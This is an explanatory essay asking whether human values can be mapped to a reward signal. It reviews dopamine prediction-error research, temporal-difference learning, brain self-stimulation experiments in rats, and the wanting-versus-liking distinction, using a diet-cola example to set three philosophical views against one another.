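# Can human values be mapped to a reward signal? Evidence from dopamine, sweeteners and human choice

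## What would it mean for human values to be a reward signal?

The reward system is a set of connected brain structures that respond to food, sex, pain and social contact, and that change how an animal behaves the next time it meets them. Since the mid-1990s, neuroscientists have had a mathematical account of what some of its cells do. The account comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that studies how an agent can improve its behaviour by trial and error from only observations and a number called reward. Its success has revived an old question in the philosophy of mind, which is whether people care about many different things or care only about the activity of one circuit and pursue everything else for the sake of that.

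Suppose a woman drinks a can of diet cola every afternoon. She enjoys the sweetness, and she buys it partly because she knows it contains almost no energy. She also cares about honesty enough to correct a restaurant bill that undercharges her, and she cares about her two children more than about anything else. If a neuroscientist had a complete record of activity in her reward system for a year, it would very probably show a response to the sweetness. It is less clear whether it would show that she knows about the calories, since that knowledge is a belief about what is in the can. Her honesty might appear as a burst of activity when the waiter thanks her, as a dip when she thinks of keeping quiet, or hardly at all. If there were a burst, someone reading the record would still have to decide whether she corrected the bill in order to get it.

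"Reading values off the circuit" could mean that an observer can infer what a person values from the activity, or it could mean something much stronger, that the activity is what the person values. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) describes the difficulty with the stronger claim as a conflict between two requirements. Reward in a human has to drive learning, so it should be simple enough to match inborn signals, but it should also be what the person is trying to achieve. A burst of firing in the midbrain is simple enough to drive learning, and people do try to achieve their children's welfare, but it is not obvious that any one thing meets both requirements.

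### The terms

A reward signal is activity in the brain that marks an event as good or bad and changes what the brain learns from it. A primary reinforcer is an event that triggers this signal without prior learning. Sweet taste and pain are standard examples, and de Font-Reaulx lists high-calorie food, sexual activity and bodily harm. A twenty-dollar bill is not a primary reinforcer, because it motivates people only once they have learned what it buys. Researchers use the word "reward" both for a thing, such as sugar, and for the signal it triggers in the brain, so the two are easy to confuse.

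The scientific definition of reward creates another problem. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) points out that the body has no receptor for reward as the eye has for light, so researchers must identify rewards by the behaviour they produce. Schultz counts anything that makes an individual come back for more as a reward, including whisky, beauty and babies. This definition works well in a laboratory, but it also makes "people value rewards" nearly true by definition, since honesty becomes a reward as soon as someone keeps returning to it. For the claim to have content, researchers must identify the reward signal independently, by finding the activity and showing how it affects learning.

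A program that plays a video game receives its score through a dedicated channel. An animal has no such channel, so its brain must work out how good things are from sensations such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace. *Where does value come from?*, by Juechems and Summerfield, calls this the reward paradox. The rule that turns events into amounts of reward is the reward function, and the theories disagree about how much of it is inborn.

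The value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, write it in the standard form:

V(x) = E[r(x) + γr(x′) + γ²r(x″) + …]

Here x is the present situation, x′ and x″ are the next ones, and r is the reward in each. E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. The philosopher Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, illustrates the difference between reward and value with coffee. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't rewarding, but it has a high expected value because it is a step towards drinking the coffee, which is rewarding. If grinding has a reward of 0, drinking has a reward of 10 and comes two steps later, and γ is 0.9, then the value of grinding is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1.

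In everyday use, a person's values are the things she pursues for their own sake and would still endorse on reflection. The technical term leaves out both conditions, so it can apply to grinding beans, which hardly anyone would list among their values. The first condition requires a distinction between ends and means. The psychologist Rigoli (2026) draws this distinction in *On the origin of the reward function*, but notes that running can be both for someone who enjoys it and also wants to be healthy. The second condition excludes the next cigarette of a smoker who wishes he had never started, however much reward his brain predicts from it. It also distinguishes values from wanting, the pull to obtain something, and from liking, the pleasure of having it. Experiments can separate wanting from liking, and a person may reject either on reflection.

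Actor-critic is one of several ways to acquire a value function in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts reward and the actor chooses what to do. When things turn out better or worse than the critic predicted, the difference is a reward prediction error. It corrects the critic and makes the actor more or less likely to repeat what it just did. This error is easy to confuse with the reward itself, but a cola exactly as sweet as the woman expected produces no error when she tastes it, however sweet it is. Anyone who treated a record of her prediction errors as a list of her values would therefore miss whatever she has come to count on, which might well include her children.

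### The circuit

These dopamine neurons are in the midbrain, mainly in the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. They release dopamine, a chemical that affects learning and motivation, mostly into the striatum, a cluster of nuclei deep in the forebrain that helps to select actions. In the usual model, as Millidge and colleagues describe it, the dopamine neurons combine incoming reward with changes in the striatum's predictions, and the resulting error adjusts the connections from the cortex to the striatum. Modellers often assign the critic to the lower part of the striatum and the actor to the upper part. The hypothalamus monitors hunger, thirst and other needs and projects to the dopamine neurons, so need can alter how rewarding a thing is. Schultz distinguishes the two systems by timing, with hypothalamic centres correcting a shortage that already exists and reward centres learning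 where food and water are before a shortage comes. Researchers also look for signals of how much a person or animal wants each option in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eye sockets, and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes. Because reward-related activity occurs in so many places, anyone who refers to "the reward signal" has to specify which activity they mean.

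### Three candidate answers

Human values may be the innate reward signal itself. On this view, biology determines which events trigger the signal, the signal is what ultimately matters to a person, and other things matter because they lead to it. The philosopher Sripada argues in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* that if humans are reinforcement learners, an inborn reward function fixes what they seek for its own sake, and learning which actions are rewarded cannot change it.

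Sripada allows for attachment, which makes this less crude than it sounds. A child who watches the Detroit Lions with his father and friends starts with inborn responses to companionship and athletic display, and eventually the team sets off the reward signal by itself. The woman's children could come to matter in a similar way. Honesty could too, if approval is an inborn reward. Rigoli does count social motives and curiosity as innate, alongside food, water, sex and pain. But each addition to the inborn list makes the answer harder to disprove and less informative, and if honesty itself were on the list, there would be nothing left to test.

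Another answer is that values belong to the value function, meaning that they are learned predictions of reward. Telling the truth has brought the woman trust and approval, so her brain now gives truth-telling a high estimate without having to look ahead to the approval. This learned estimate can differ from the inborn signal. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on reinforcement learning in brains and machines, gives the example of people who refuse a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. Their inborn reward function would score the drug as good, but their learned value function scores the plan of taking it as bad, so they refuse. Since they stand by that refusal, their values seem to correspond more closely to the learned estimate than to the signal.

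However, the case also counts against identifying values with estimates of reward. The essay presents it as a mismatch between the estimate and the reward it is supposed to track, and it is odd to locate someone's values in predictions that serve her best when they are wrong. The estimate also still depends on reward. If honesty stopped being rewarded, whoever she was with, and for long enough, the estimate ought to fall and the value with it.

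Finally, values may be learned patterns, goals or beliefs that reward shapes or informs but that are not about reward. The actor in an actor-critic system hints at this possibility. Reward trains it to do certain things in certain situations, but nothing in the tendencies it learns has to represent reward. Proposals differ on what people learn. In *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, an AI research centre at Berkeley, a friend's smile strengthens the thoughts that led someone to visit, and the resulting pattern is the value. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people learn targets for things like financial stability and moral worth, much as the body has a target for water. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) describes values as mainly concepts that people acquire through language. For de Font-Reaulx, a reward signal is evidence of how good something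 is, just as a signal from the retina is evidence of how far away something is. The person's belief is about the thing rather than the signal, in the same way that she sees a tree rather than her own retina.

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that the way a person divides up their options is part of what they value. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household, became an atheist, and still asks herself when planning lunch whether to have meat or dairy. Masha's feelings, speech and choices are secular, but she still divides up her options according to the old religious law. If values require endorsement on reflection, this division isn't one of her values, since she would disown it. The example is still a problem for the view that a person's values consist entirely of amounts of reward, received or predicted, because a habit of asking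 one question and not another isn't an amount of reward.

### What could tell them apart

The reward signal and its usual causes rarely occur separately in ordinary life, so unusual cases are more useful. Artificial sweeteners such as sucralose taste sweet but supply almost no energy. An electrode can activate the reward system without food, a friend or a child; researchers call the pursuit of such direct stimulation wireheading. A sudden change in bodily need alters what would be good for an animal before it has had any chance to learn. Loss of dopamine through disease or drugs removes much of the mechanism for learning from reward.

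| Test | Values are the innate reward signal | Values are learned predictions of reward | Values are learned patterns, goals or beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness without calories | The drink is as attractive as the signal it triggers; knowing about the calories makes no difference | The drink loses its appeal only if experience brings less reward than predicted | Knowledge alone can change the choice, depending on what the person wants from the drink |
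| An electrode in the reward system | Strong stimulation is the best thing on offer, and the person would approve of a life spent on it | Little pull before the first stimulation, a strong pull afterwards | A habit of pressing may form, but the person can refuse in advance or disown the urge |
| A sudden change in bodily need | Whatever the body now lacks becomes more valuable at once | One stored estimate stays out of date until new experience corrects it; estimates weighted by need change at once | Appetite shifts, while aims such as honesty stay where they were |
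| A loss of dopamine | If dopamine carries the signal, values fade with it | Old predictions survive for a time; new ones form poorly | The person endorses the same aims but may struggle to act on them |

Several of these predictions depend on details that the candidates leave open. For the sweetener, the prediction depends largely on whether sweet taste is the only primary reinforcer or whether the brain also gets a post-ingestive signal, meaning information about nutrients that arrives from the gut or blood after swallowing. If taste is the only reinforcer, the diet cola gives the woman the full inborn reward, and her predictions have no error to correct. If nutrients count as well, her fondness for it should weaken with experience, whether values are the signal or the prediction. A preference for real sugar over sweetener would therefore be good evidence about what the reward signal responds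 to, but weak evidence about which candidate is right. A choice that changed when someone read the label, before another sip, would be stronger evidence for deciding between the candidates.

Changes in bodily need allow a sharper test of a narrower claim, that the brain stores one fixed value for each situation. Millidge and colleagues consider an animal that has learned to avoid a very salty liquid and then runs short of salt for the first time. If the brain uses plain temporal-difference learning, the standard way of training a value function from successive predictions, the animal should keep avoiding the liquid until it happens to taste it, and then change its behavior gradually. If the brain instead keeps a separate estimate for each type of reward and weights each one by present need, avoidance can turn into approach immediately. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*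 makes a similar prediction by letting bodily state adjust how strongly a cue attracts the animal. An immediate change would therefore count against the fixed-value claim, but not against the broader idea that values are predictions.

Loss of dopamine is the hardest test to interpret because dopamine affects motivation as well as learning. A patient who stops pursuing things may have lost the aims themselves or only the motivation to act on them, and reduced activity is consistent with all three candidates.

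The candidates also make the same predictions about most of an ordinary day. The woman will enjoy her cola and eat when she is hungry, and her reward system will respond when her children laugh. All of the candidates also predict that someone who has had the electrode switched on many times may reach for the button. Under each of them, activity in the woman's ventromedial prefrontal cortex could rise with whatever she is about to choose, because reward and the things she values have gone together since infancy. A scan that showed the same region active for a sweet drink and for an honest act would help an observer infer her preferences, but it would not show whether she wanted the activity itself.

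To test whether human values are a reward signal, we need to look at what people choose after learning a fact, before they experience any new reward, and at whether they still endorse a pursuit after thinking it over. Researchers can control what an animal has tasted and observe what it will work for, but they cannot find out what it would endorse, so evidence about endorsement has to come from people.

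## What do dopamine neurons signal?

When a monkey unexpectedly gets a few drops of fruit juice, most of the dopamine neurons in its midbrain fire in a short burst. Once the monkey learns that a cue, such as a light, predicts the juice, the neurons fire at the cue instead of the juice. The burst therefore doesn't simply mark good things, and researchers can't list what an animal values just by noting what makes these neurons fire.

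Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, explained about a decade of recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons. In one task a light came on, the monkey reached for a lever, and juice followed when it touched the lever. Early in training the neurons fired just after the juice arrived. After several days the monkey reached as soon as it saw the light, and by then the neurons fired at the light and hardly responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell well below its background rate exactly when the juice would normally have come. Nothing in the room marked that moment, and the light had come on more than a second earlier, so the monkey's brain must have stored both that juice was coming and when. When experimenters delivered the juice half a second early or late, the neurons again fired at the juice.

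Between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons showed these responses. A morsel of apple produced the same kind of burst as juice. A puff of air on the hand or a drop of salty water in the mouth did not, although an unfamiliar object could evoke a burst the first few times the monkey saw it. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) reports that the bursts last one or two tenths of a second. Schultz and colleagues proposed that the neurons signal a reward prediction error, meaning that they fire more than usual when an outcome is better than predicted, less when it is worse, and at their usual rate when the prediction was right.

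### The equation

The proposal uses temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed in the 1980s. Its error term is:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the animal has just left, and s′ is the one it has just entered. V(s) and V(s′) are its learned estimates of the reward to come from each. The reward it received in between is r, and γ is again the discount on later reward. The error, δ, is the reward the animal received plus the discounted reward it now expects, minus the reward it had expected. The brain then adds a fraction of the error to the old estimate, so that V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ, where α is the learning rate.

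Suppose a cue always comes before juice with a reward value of 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and nothing happens after the juice, so V(s′) is 0.

| Trial | Prediction when the cue appears | Error if the juice comes | Error if the juice does not come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.875 |

On the first trial the juice is completely unexpected, so the error is 1. Half of each error goes into the prediction, so the error falls to 0.5 on the second trial and 0.25 on the third. If the experimenter then withholds the juice on the fourth trial, the error is −0.875, which corresponds to the dip in the recordings.

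The same equation explains the burst at the light. The monkey cannot tell when the next light will come, so its prediction just before the light is close to 0. The prediction jumps when the light appears, even though there is no juice yet. If γ is 1, the errors at the light on the four trials are 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so the error at the light rises by as much as the error at the juice falls. With a chain of cues, the burst should move back to the earliest reliable one, and leaving out a later cue should produce a dip at the time it was due. Schultz and colleagues proposed both predictions as tests of the model.

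A prediction error that comes before the reward is useful to an animal. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not reach the dead end until many steps later, and it has to work out which turn was the mistake. If it has learned to estimate the reward it can expect from each place, the error comes at the wrong turn, because the estimate drops there.

### What the size of a burst leaves out

In the table, the juice is as good on the fourth trial as on the first, but it produces only an eighth of the error. After enough trials it produces almost no error, yet the monkey still reaches for the lever every time. The size of a dopamine burst is therefore closer to a measure of how much the animal's prospects have just improved, and does not measure how much the animal values something.

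An observer also cannot tell from a single burst what caused it. A prediction error of 0.5 could come from a reward of 1 when the animal predicted 0.5, a reward of 0.5 when it predicted nothing, or a cue that signals a later reward. To distinguish these, the observer would need to know what the animal had predicted.

Dopamine bursts can provide evidence about an animal's preferences when an experimenter controls what the animal expects. Schultz concludes that the bursts code the difference between the utility the animal receives and the utility it expected, where utility is what a reward is worth to the animal as shown by its choices. But people's expectations are rarely controlled in daily life. In a year-long record of one person's dopamine activity, the largest bursts might come from a refund she had forgotten about, because it was unexpected, rather than from the things she values most.

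The burst is also much the same for apple and juice, so it doesn't indicate which reward the animal received. Schultz and colleagues noted that an animal learning only from this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They inferred that other parts of the brain must keep track of what each reward is, so anyone trying to read values from the brain would have to study those parts too.

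The equation takes r as given, which is the most important gap for the question of whether values are a reward signal. Schultz and colleagues list access to some measure of reward as the first thing a brain would need to compute the error, but their recordings do not show where that measure comes from or which events count towards it. A monkey's neurons would produce the same pattern whether r stood for sweetness, calories or relief from thirst. Someone who holds that values are the innate reward signal therefore has to find r somewhere upstream of the dopamine neurons, because the output of these neurons is already a comparison between reward and prediction.

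Similar prediction errors can also accompany different behaviour. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 people and three macaques on a task with two options, only one of which was rewarded. The rewarded option changed from time to time, and one missing reward was enough to show that it had changed. People switched options after an unrewarded trial 96 per cent of the time, and the macaques 71 per cent. Yet brain scans showed activity related to prediction errors in largely the same regions in both species. The scans measured blood flow and not dopamine, so they cannot show that the dopamine signals were alike, but they suggest that much of the difference between the species lies in how the prefrontal cortex uses the error.

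### Does the error cause the learning?

The recordings show that dopamine activity accompanies learning, but the neurons might only reflect learning that happens elsewhere. To test this, researchers have used an effect called blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light together with a sound, and food still follows every time. Yet when the rat later hears the sound alone, it behaves as if the sound predicted nothing. The light already predicted the food completely, so there was no prediction error to teach the rat about the sound.

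In *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001) repeated the procedure with monkeys while recording from dopamine neurons. The monkeys saw one picture that predicted juice and another that did not. The experimenters then added a new picture to each and gave juice after both pairs. Both new pictures came before juice equally often, but the juice was a surprise only when the original picture had not predicted it. When the monkeys later saw the new pictures alone, they had learned mainly about the one that had come before surprising juice, and their dopamine neurons responded mainly to that one too. This rules out the idea that the neurons come to respond to anything that regularly precedes a reward.

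If a missing error prevents learning, then an artificial error should restore it. *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) tested this in rats whose dopamine neurons had been modified to fire in response to light from an optical fibre. The rats first learned that a sound meant sugar water was available. A lamp then came on with the sound, which already predicted the sugar water and so would normally block learning about the lamp. In one group, the experimenters activated the dopamine neurons for a second as the rat received the sugar water. When these rats later saw the lamp alone, they spent more time at the reward port on the first trial than two control groups. One control group received the same stimulation between trials, when it could not act as an error about the sugar water, and learned little about the lamp.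 The effect was not large, and the difference between groups over all three test trials just missed statistical significance.

A second experiment counteracted the dip. The rats had learned to expect sugar water after a sound, and the experimenters replaced it with plain water. Control rats soon lost interest. Rats that received dopamine stimulation with the plain water kept coming to the port, and the next day, without stimulation, they still entered it more quickly than the controls. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that in later studies, briefly inhibiting the neurons had the effect of a negative error.

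Steinberg and colleagues also checked whether the stimulation had simply made the sugar water more desirable. They gave rats two flavours of sugar water that the rats liked equally and stimulated the neurons while the rats drank one of them. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour, even though extra dopamine at the moment of reward changed what rats learned about a lamp. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a drink is worth whatever dopamine activity accompanies it, although one comparison between two similar drinks is not conclusive.

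These experiments leave open what animals learn from dopamine signals. In the standard model, dopamine adds value to whatever came before, so the lamp itself becomes attractive. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments with rats that suggest otherwise. The researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while the rats were learning which events go together, sometimes with a reward and sometimes without one. The rats learned to connect each cue with what followed it, even if that was another cue with no value to them, but the cues did not gain value of their own. Dudhabhate and Costa count learning without any reward among the strongest challenges to the standard view. One reply is that dopamine still signals a prediction error, but about upcoming events in general and not only rewards, so a burst would not necessarily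 mean that something good had happened.

### Different neurons, different errors

The original model has one prediction and one error for the whole population of neurons. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) found that when the size of a reward varied unpredictably, some dopamine neurons in mice switched from a dip in firing to a burst at quite small rewards and others only at large ones. The researchers proposed that the brain learns a range of predictions, some optimistic and some pessimistic, because different cells give different weight to good and bad surprises.

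Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. A prediction that moves equally far after good and bad surprises of the same size settles at 0.5, the average. If it moves three times as far after the good ones, it settles at the value V where 3 × (1 − V) = V, which is 0.75. With the weights reversed, it settles at 0.25. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2026) connects this kind of uneven learning to a statistic called an expectile, which takes the place of the average. The brain can use a set of such predictions to estimate how widely the outcomes vary as well as their average. Because the predictions differ, a single drink can produce a dip in one neuron's firing and a burst in its neighbour's.

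Some dopamine neurons do not signal any kind of reward prediction error. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, the classic prediction-error pattern is clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum. Even there, dopamine can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects, when the error ought to be zero. Defenders of the model can explain this rise if the animal's estimate of value climbs more and more steeply near the goal, so that each step produces a small positive error. Other findings led researchers to suggest that several value functions run in parallel, as in the model by Millidge and colleagues, which keeps a separate estimate for each type of reward. These explanations are reasonable, but each one makes it harder to tell what a given burst of dopamine signals.

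Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, at its rear end, signals a different kind of error. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on a sound. Dopamine release in this region followed the difference between what a mouse did and what it usually did after hearing that sound, regardless of the action's value. The mice therefore needed ordinary reward prediction errors to learn which side was rewarded. Once they had started to choose correctly, the action error strengthened the link between sound and movement because they kept repeating it. This gives some support to the idea that reward can start a pattern of behaviour which then continues without it. But a habit is not a value in the sense of something a person would endorse, since people sometimes do things out of habit that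 they didn't intend to do.

### Looking ahead or looking back

All of these models assume that an animal learns what is likely to follow a cue. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals mostly learn what comes before an important event. In their model, the brain checks what preceded such an event, and dopamine marks which events are important enough to check this way.

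The two directions can give very different numbers. Suppose that every reward comes after a tone, but only one tone in ten leads to a reward. Looking ahead from the tone, the chance of reward is 10 per cent. Looking back from the reward, the chance that there was a tone is 100 per cent. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, explain how an animal could store only the backward figure and calculate the forward one when it needs it:

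P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

In this example that is 1 × 1/10, or 0.1.

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to decide between the two. Mice first learned that an odour led to a reward three times in four. One group then began to receive extra rewards between trials without warning. A second group also received extra rewards, but a different odour came before each one. The original odour still led to reward as often as before in both groups. If animals learn by looking back from rewards, both kinds of extra reward should weaken the response to the original odour, because it now precedes a smaller share of all rewards. Only the mice given extra rewards without warning licked less after the original odour and had a smaller dopamine response to it. *Phasic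 dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) shows that temporal-difference learning explains this result well. A mouse that can get a free reward at any moment already expects more reward before the odour arrives, so the odour raises that expectation less.

Jeong and colleagues reply that the mice may have partly treated the two odours as one. If so, every announced reward still came after "an odour", and the backward link would have survived. They also report a new experiment, in which mice learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar water half the time. One group then heard tone A without reward until they stopped licking for it. A second group had the same unrewarded A trials mixed with B trials that still brought rewards. When tone A was rewarded again, the first group recovered within a few trials. The second group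 took as long as they had in their original training, and 40 per cent never recovered. This fits the backward view, on which the link weakens only when a reward arrives without tone A. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine at the rewards on B trials, the mice kept their memory of tone A.

Evidence from the timing of rewards also supports the backward view. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained one group of mice with about a minute between trials and another with about ten minutes. The first group needed 94 trials on average to learn that a tone predicted sugar water, while the second needed about nine. Total training time was the same, so nine out of ten trials in the first group had apparently contributed nothing. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after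 36 trials in the first group and fewer than four in the second. Nothing in the temporal-difference equation ties the learning rate to the time between rewards. Its defenders could add such a rule, but only to fit the results, whereas the backward model already predicts it.

The dispute is unresolved. The backward model can explain Qian's result only with an extra assumption about similar odours, and the prediction-error model can explain Burke's only with one about time. Most of the evidence for each model comes from laboratories that favour it. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably between paradigms, with the standard model due for major improvement or replacement. Even if the backward model is correct, values would be no easier to read from dopamine, because in that model a burst at a reward controls whether the brain updates its record of what came before.

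Dopamine may also affect behaviour immediately, without learning. Hennig and colleagues reanalysed data from several earlier studies and found that mice licked more on trials when the dopamine response to the cue happened to be larger. The mice also licked more after chance dopamine peaks between trials, when no cue had appeared. Mood or alertness could explain some of this by raising both dopamine and licking, but they cannot easily explain an earlier experiment in which researchers inhibited the dopamine neurons on a random half of trials and the mice licked less on those trials. Part of what looks like a teaching signal may therefore directly motivate action, which is close to what other researchers mean by wanting.

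### Birds that practise alone

In nearly all of these experiments the reward was food or drink. A young male zebra finch learns to sing without being fed for good attempts. He listens to an adult, then practises for weeks until his song resembles the adult's. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar and colleagues (2016) recorded from dopamine neurons in finches while playing a noise over one syllable in some renditions of the song, so that the bird heard himself get it wrong. Neurons that run to Area X, the part of the striatum that birds use for song, fired less after the noise. In renditions where the noise didn't play, they fired more at the point in the song where it could have.

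That experiment interfered with a finished song. *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (Kasdin et al., 2025) followed young finches as they learned to sing, without adding any noise. Dopamine in Area X rose after a rendition that was closer to the bird's eventual adult song than his recent attempts, and fell after one that was further away. The dopamine signal also predicted how the song would later change. Because the comparison was with recent attempts, a rendition that would raise dopamine one week could lower it a few weeks later, when the bird had improved.

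A finch learns his particular song from an adult, so that song cannot be on an inborn list of primary reinforcers. He must instead inherit something like a tendency to treat a match with the song he heard as good. The value r in the equation can then depend on a learned standard, even though the machinery that uses it is inborn. This makes the view that values are an innate reward signal more flexible than it first appears, but also harder to distinguish from the view that values are learned. If people have anything similar for honesty or good workmanship, their dopamine neurons would respond when they did better or worse than they had come to expect of themselves, and a reliably honest person's neurons would hardly respond to their own honesty. The finch experiments do not show whether a bird practises to match the song or to get the burst of dopamine that follows a match.

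## Do animals work for the reward signal or for things in the world?

Juice and a well-sung syllable normally come together with the brain activity they cause, so an animal that pursues them could be after either. An electrode can separate the two by stimulating the brain directly. In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, put electrodes in rats' brains. He let one rat roam an open field and pressed a button to send a quarter-second of current into its brain, and the rat kept going back to where it had last received the current (National Academy of Sciences, *James Olds*, 1999). *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that current in several parts of the brain could act as a reward. In Olds's own popular account, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, the first rat able to stimulate itself did so about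 every five seconds.

Later rats pressed much faster. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, describes a small box with a pedal in front of its only opening, so that a rat looking out would step on it by accident. Without current, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour and at most five times an hour after that. When the pedal delivered half a second of current to a rewarding site, they pressed it at least 200 times in the first hour. With an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus they often reached 5,000 presses an hour, and at one site in the midbrain, 7,000.

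Rats endured shocks and went without sleep to stimulate their own brains. In one test, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, but then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at another. Well-fed rats crossed for brain stimulation at shock levels that stopped rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours from crossing for food. Another rat pressed for stimulation more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Not every electrode site kept rats pressing like this, and rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down considerably when they could use the pedal all day.

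The rats also did not need a fresh dose of current to start seeking more. Olds trained some to run a maze to reach the pedal and timed each day's first run, before they had received any current that day. Their average time fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to about 12 on the fourth, so they must have remembered the pedal overnight.

These experiments show that artificial stimulation can take over an animal's behaviour once the animal has experienced it. Rats with electrodes at the best sites first stepped on the pedal by accident, and they began to search the box eagerly only after the first shock. This doesn't show that an ordinary rat looking for food is really looking for what the electrode supplies. The rats would behave the same way whether food had been the best source they knew of what the electrode supplies, or the current had trained them to want the pedal, as it might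 train them to want anything else. Unlike rats, human patients with electrodes can say what they think of their own button-pressing.

It is also unclear whether the electrode delivered one general signal of goodness. It activated every cell within about half a millimetre, and its effect depended on its location. At some sites, rats pressed more when they were hungry. One castrated rat, with its electrode in the upper striatum, stopped pressing as its male hormones declined and started again after testosterone injections. Across 16 rats, testosterone tended to lower the pressing rate at sites where hunger raised it. Olds concluded that the reward system contains separate parts for food, sex and other needs. If so, some of these rats may have been getting something like the effect of food without the food, rather than the one thing they had always wanted.

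### Wanting without liking

A rat that presses a pedal thousands of times an hour looks as though it is enjoying itself. In the 1980s, the leading theory was that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. To test this, researchers needed a measure of pleasure that did not depend on how hard an animal worked, so they used facial expressions. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats make similar movements.

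*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) recalls that Berridge's group expected drugs that block dopamine to suppress the happy reactions to sugar, but they didn't. The group then used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in rats' striatum. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats. The experimenters could also train them to find a sweet taste aversive, after which the rats gaped at it.

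Berridge and Robinson inferred that dopamine makes an animal want a reward but has little to do with how much the animal likes it. They call this kind of wanting incentive salience, meaning the power of a thing, or of a cue for it, to attract the animal and grab its attention. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), they also denied that dopamine was needed for learning about rewards. The later experiments in which rats learned about a lamp through artificial dopamine bursts count against that claim, at least in its broad form.

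Facial reactions are an imperfect measure of pleasure. According to *Taste* (2011), a textbook chapter, the brainstem alone can produce taste-specific reactions in animals without a forebrain, so a rat that licks its lips may not be enjoying the taste. But the reactions also change with what an animal has learned and what its body needs, so they are not just a fixed reflex to sugar.

*Reward without dopamine* (Cannon and Palmiter, 2003) supports the same conclusion with mice genetically altered so that they cannot make dopamine. The study recorded every lick the mice took from two bottles. They preferred both sugar water and water with saccharin, a calorie-free sweetener, to plain water. Once they started drinking something sweet, they licked faster and for longer than normal mice, but they started less often and took fewer licks in total. Young mice that had never eaten with dopamine in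 their brains also showed the preference, so it cannot have been left over from earlier learning.

Raising dopamine increases wanting but not liking. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with about 70 per cent more dopamine than usual between their neurons. They were keener than normal mice to get a sweet reward at the end of a runway, but their facial reactions to sugar showed no more pleasure.

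It is less certain whether mice can learn where to find a reward without dopamine. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), a commentary, discusses mice that had no dopamine but received caffeine to get them moving. When researchers later restored their dopamine and tested them again, the mice showed that they had already learned which arm of a T-shaped maze held food. But in *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006) found that caffeine did not help such mice to prefer a lever that delivered food over one that did nothing. Going to a place and pressing a lever may depend on dopamine to different degrees.

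Because wanting and liking are separate, anyone who identifies an animal's values with its reward signal has to choose which signal they mean. If it is dopamine, a mouse without any should have no reason to prefer sugar, yet it does. If it is whatever makes an animal lick its lips, an animal can receive the full signal and still starve next to its food.

### What a rat knows about its lever

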